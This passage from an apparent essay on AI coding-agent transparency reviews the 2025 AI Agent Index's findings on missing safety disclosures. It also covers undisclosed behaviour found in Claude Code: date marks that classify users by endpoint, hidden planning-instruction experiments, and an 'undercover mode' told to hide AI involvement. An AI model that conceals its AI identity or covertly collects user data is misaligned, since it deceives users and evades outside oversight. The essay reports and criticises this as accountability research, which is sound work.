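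A short deadline would keep most of these benefits. The finder could save the evidence, record the program's hash, ask another person to repeat the test, and then give the vendor a day or two to comment, as journalists do. If the vendor used that time to switch the behaviour off, its users would at least be protected, and the finder would still have the evidence.

### What vendors disclose without being caught

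In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how much companies publish about 30 widely used agents. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each, such as its developer, tools, approval rules and safety testing. They used documentation, websites, papers and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents' behaviour.

They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Among the eight safety fields for each agent, 135 of 240 entries (56%) had none. Enterprise agents had the highest share of missing safety information (66%), and chat agents, the group that includes Claude Code, had the lowest (44%). Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and only three had documented testing by an outside party.

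The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. By publication, 23% had replied in some form, and only four had sent substantive comments.

Claude Code was the only agent in the index with public information on all eight safety entries. It is also the client in which outsiders have found the most undisclosed behaviour. Both can be true because the entries cover matters such as guardrails, isolation from the rest of the computer, evaluations and outside testing. A company could complete them all without mentioning that its client classifies users by endpoint or tests different planning instructions. The index also stops at 31 December 2025, before the date marks and the plan mode experiment.

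Some of the index's findings make the undisclosed behaviour look less exceptional. For 21 of the 30 agents, the index found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Anthropic's undercover mode was unusual mainly because it had written instructions to hide the AI's involvement.

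The index also found that 18 of the 30 agents have a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, or some other programme for reporting vulnerabilities. It does not record any equivalent channel for asking whether a behaviour is intentional.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is probably insufficient and that governments may need to require structured disclosure. For coding agents, governments could require vendors to disclose what the client sends besides the conversation, where that data goes, which settings stop it from being sent, and which instructions the vendor can change remotely. The burden would be reasonable, since Anthropic's page for gateway operators already covers part of this. A vendor could still leave something out, so somebody would have to check the disclosure against the program.

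### What the six cases leave out

These cases do not show that Anthropic hides more than its competitors. Claude Code is very popular and much of it is readable JavaScript, so many people inspect it. On 7 January 2026, for example, *Claude 2.1.0* (denysvitali, 2026) listed strings that had disappeared from the program, even a holiday message about usage limits. Thereallo's copy was signed on 29 June, one day before the post about the date marks. A less popular client could contain similar code for years without anyone inspecting it.

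One reader wanted cereblab to test Cursor, but the published comparisons covered only Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Because Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, an unannounced feature in them is less likely to be reported as hidden code.

People also find some kinds of behaviour sooner than others. ramoz and Zechner both started looking because Claude was behaving differently. The date marks, which did not change the answers people received, lasted 89 days. This small sample suggests that outsiders are slowest to find data collection with no visible effect, which is also the kind that affected users most.

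Null results are rare because few people write articles about finding nothing. The Stochastic Parrot published a useful exception, having detected no project uploads in nine runs across three rival clients. But three runs per client cannot rule out much. If a client did something at random in one session out of four, three runs would miss it 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). If it did so in one session out of twenty, an analyst would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

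Even that calculation holds only if every run is equally likely to trigger the behaviour. For conditional behaviour such as the date marks, varying the time zone, endpoint and account type would probably reveal more than repeating the same run.

Incident databases are not a reliable way to correct for these gaps. The OECD's entries on Claude Code and Grok Build are both AI-written. The Claude Code entry, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*, explains why the date marks count as an incident by describing a boss whose use of AI projections damaged employees' mental health, which evidently belongs to a different case.

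The largest gap in what outsiders know is on the vendors' servers, and it may be growing. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same agents three months apart and found that rules on behaviour were moving out of prompts and into configuration, some of which is remote.

What a vendor does with data after receiving it is even harder to inspect. Axios reports that when Anthropic introduced its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping users' data from them for 30 days for safety work, although several business customers had agreements that it would retain nothing. A customer would not have found the new retention period by comparing requests recorded before and after the change.
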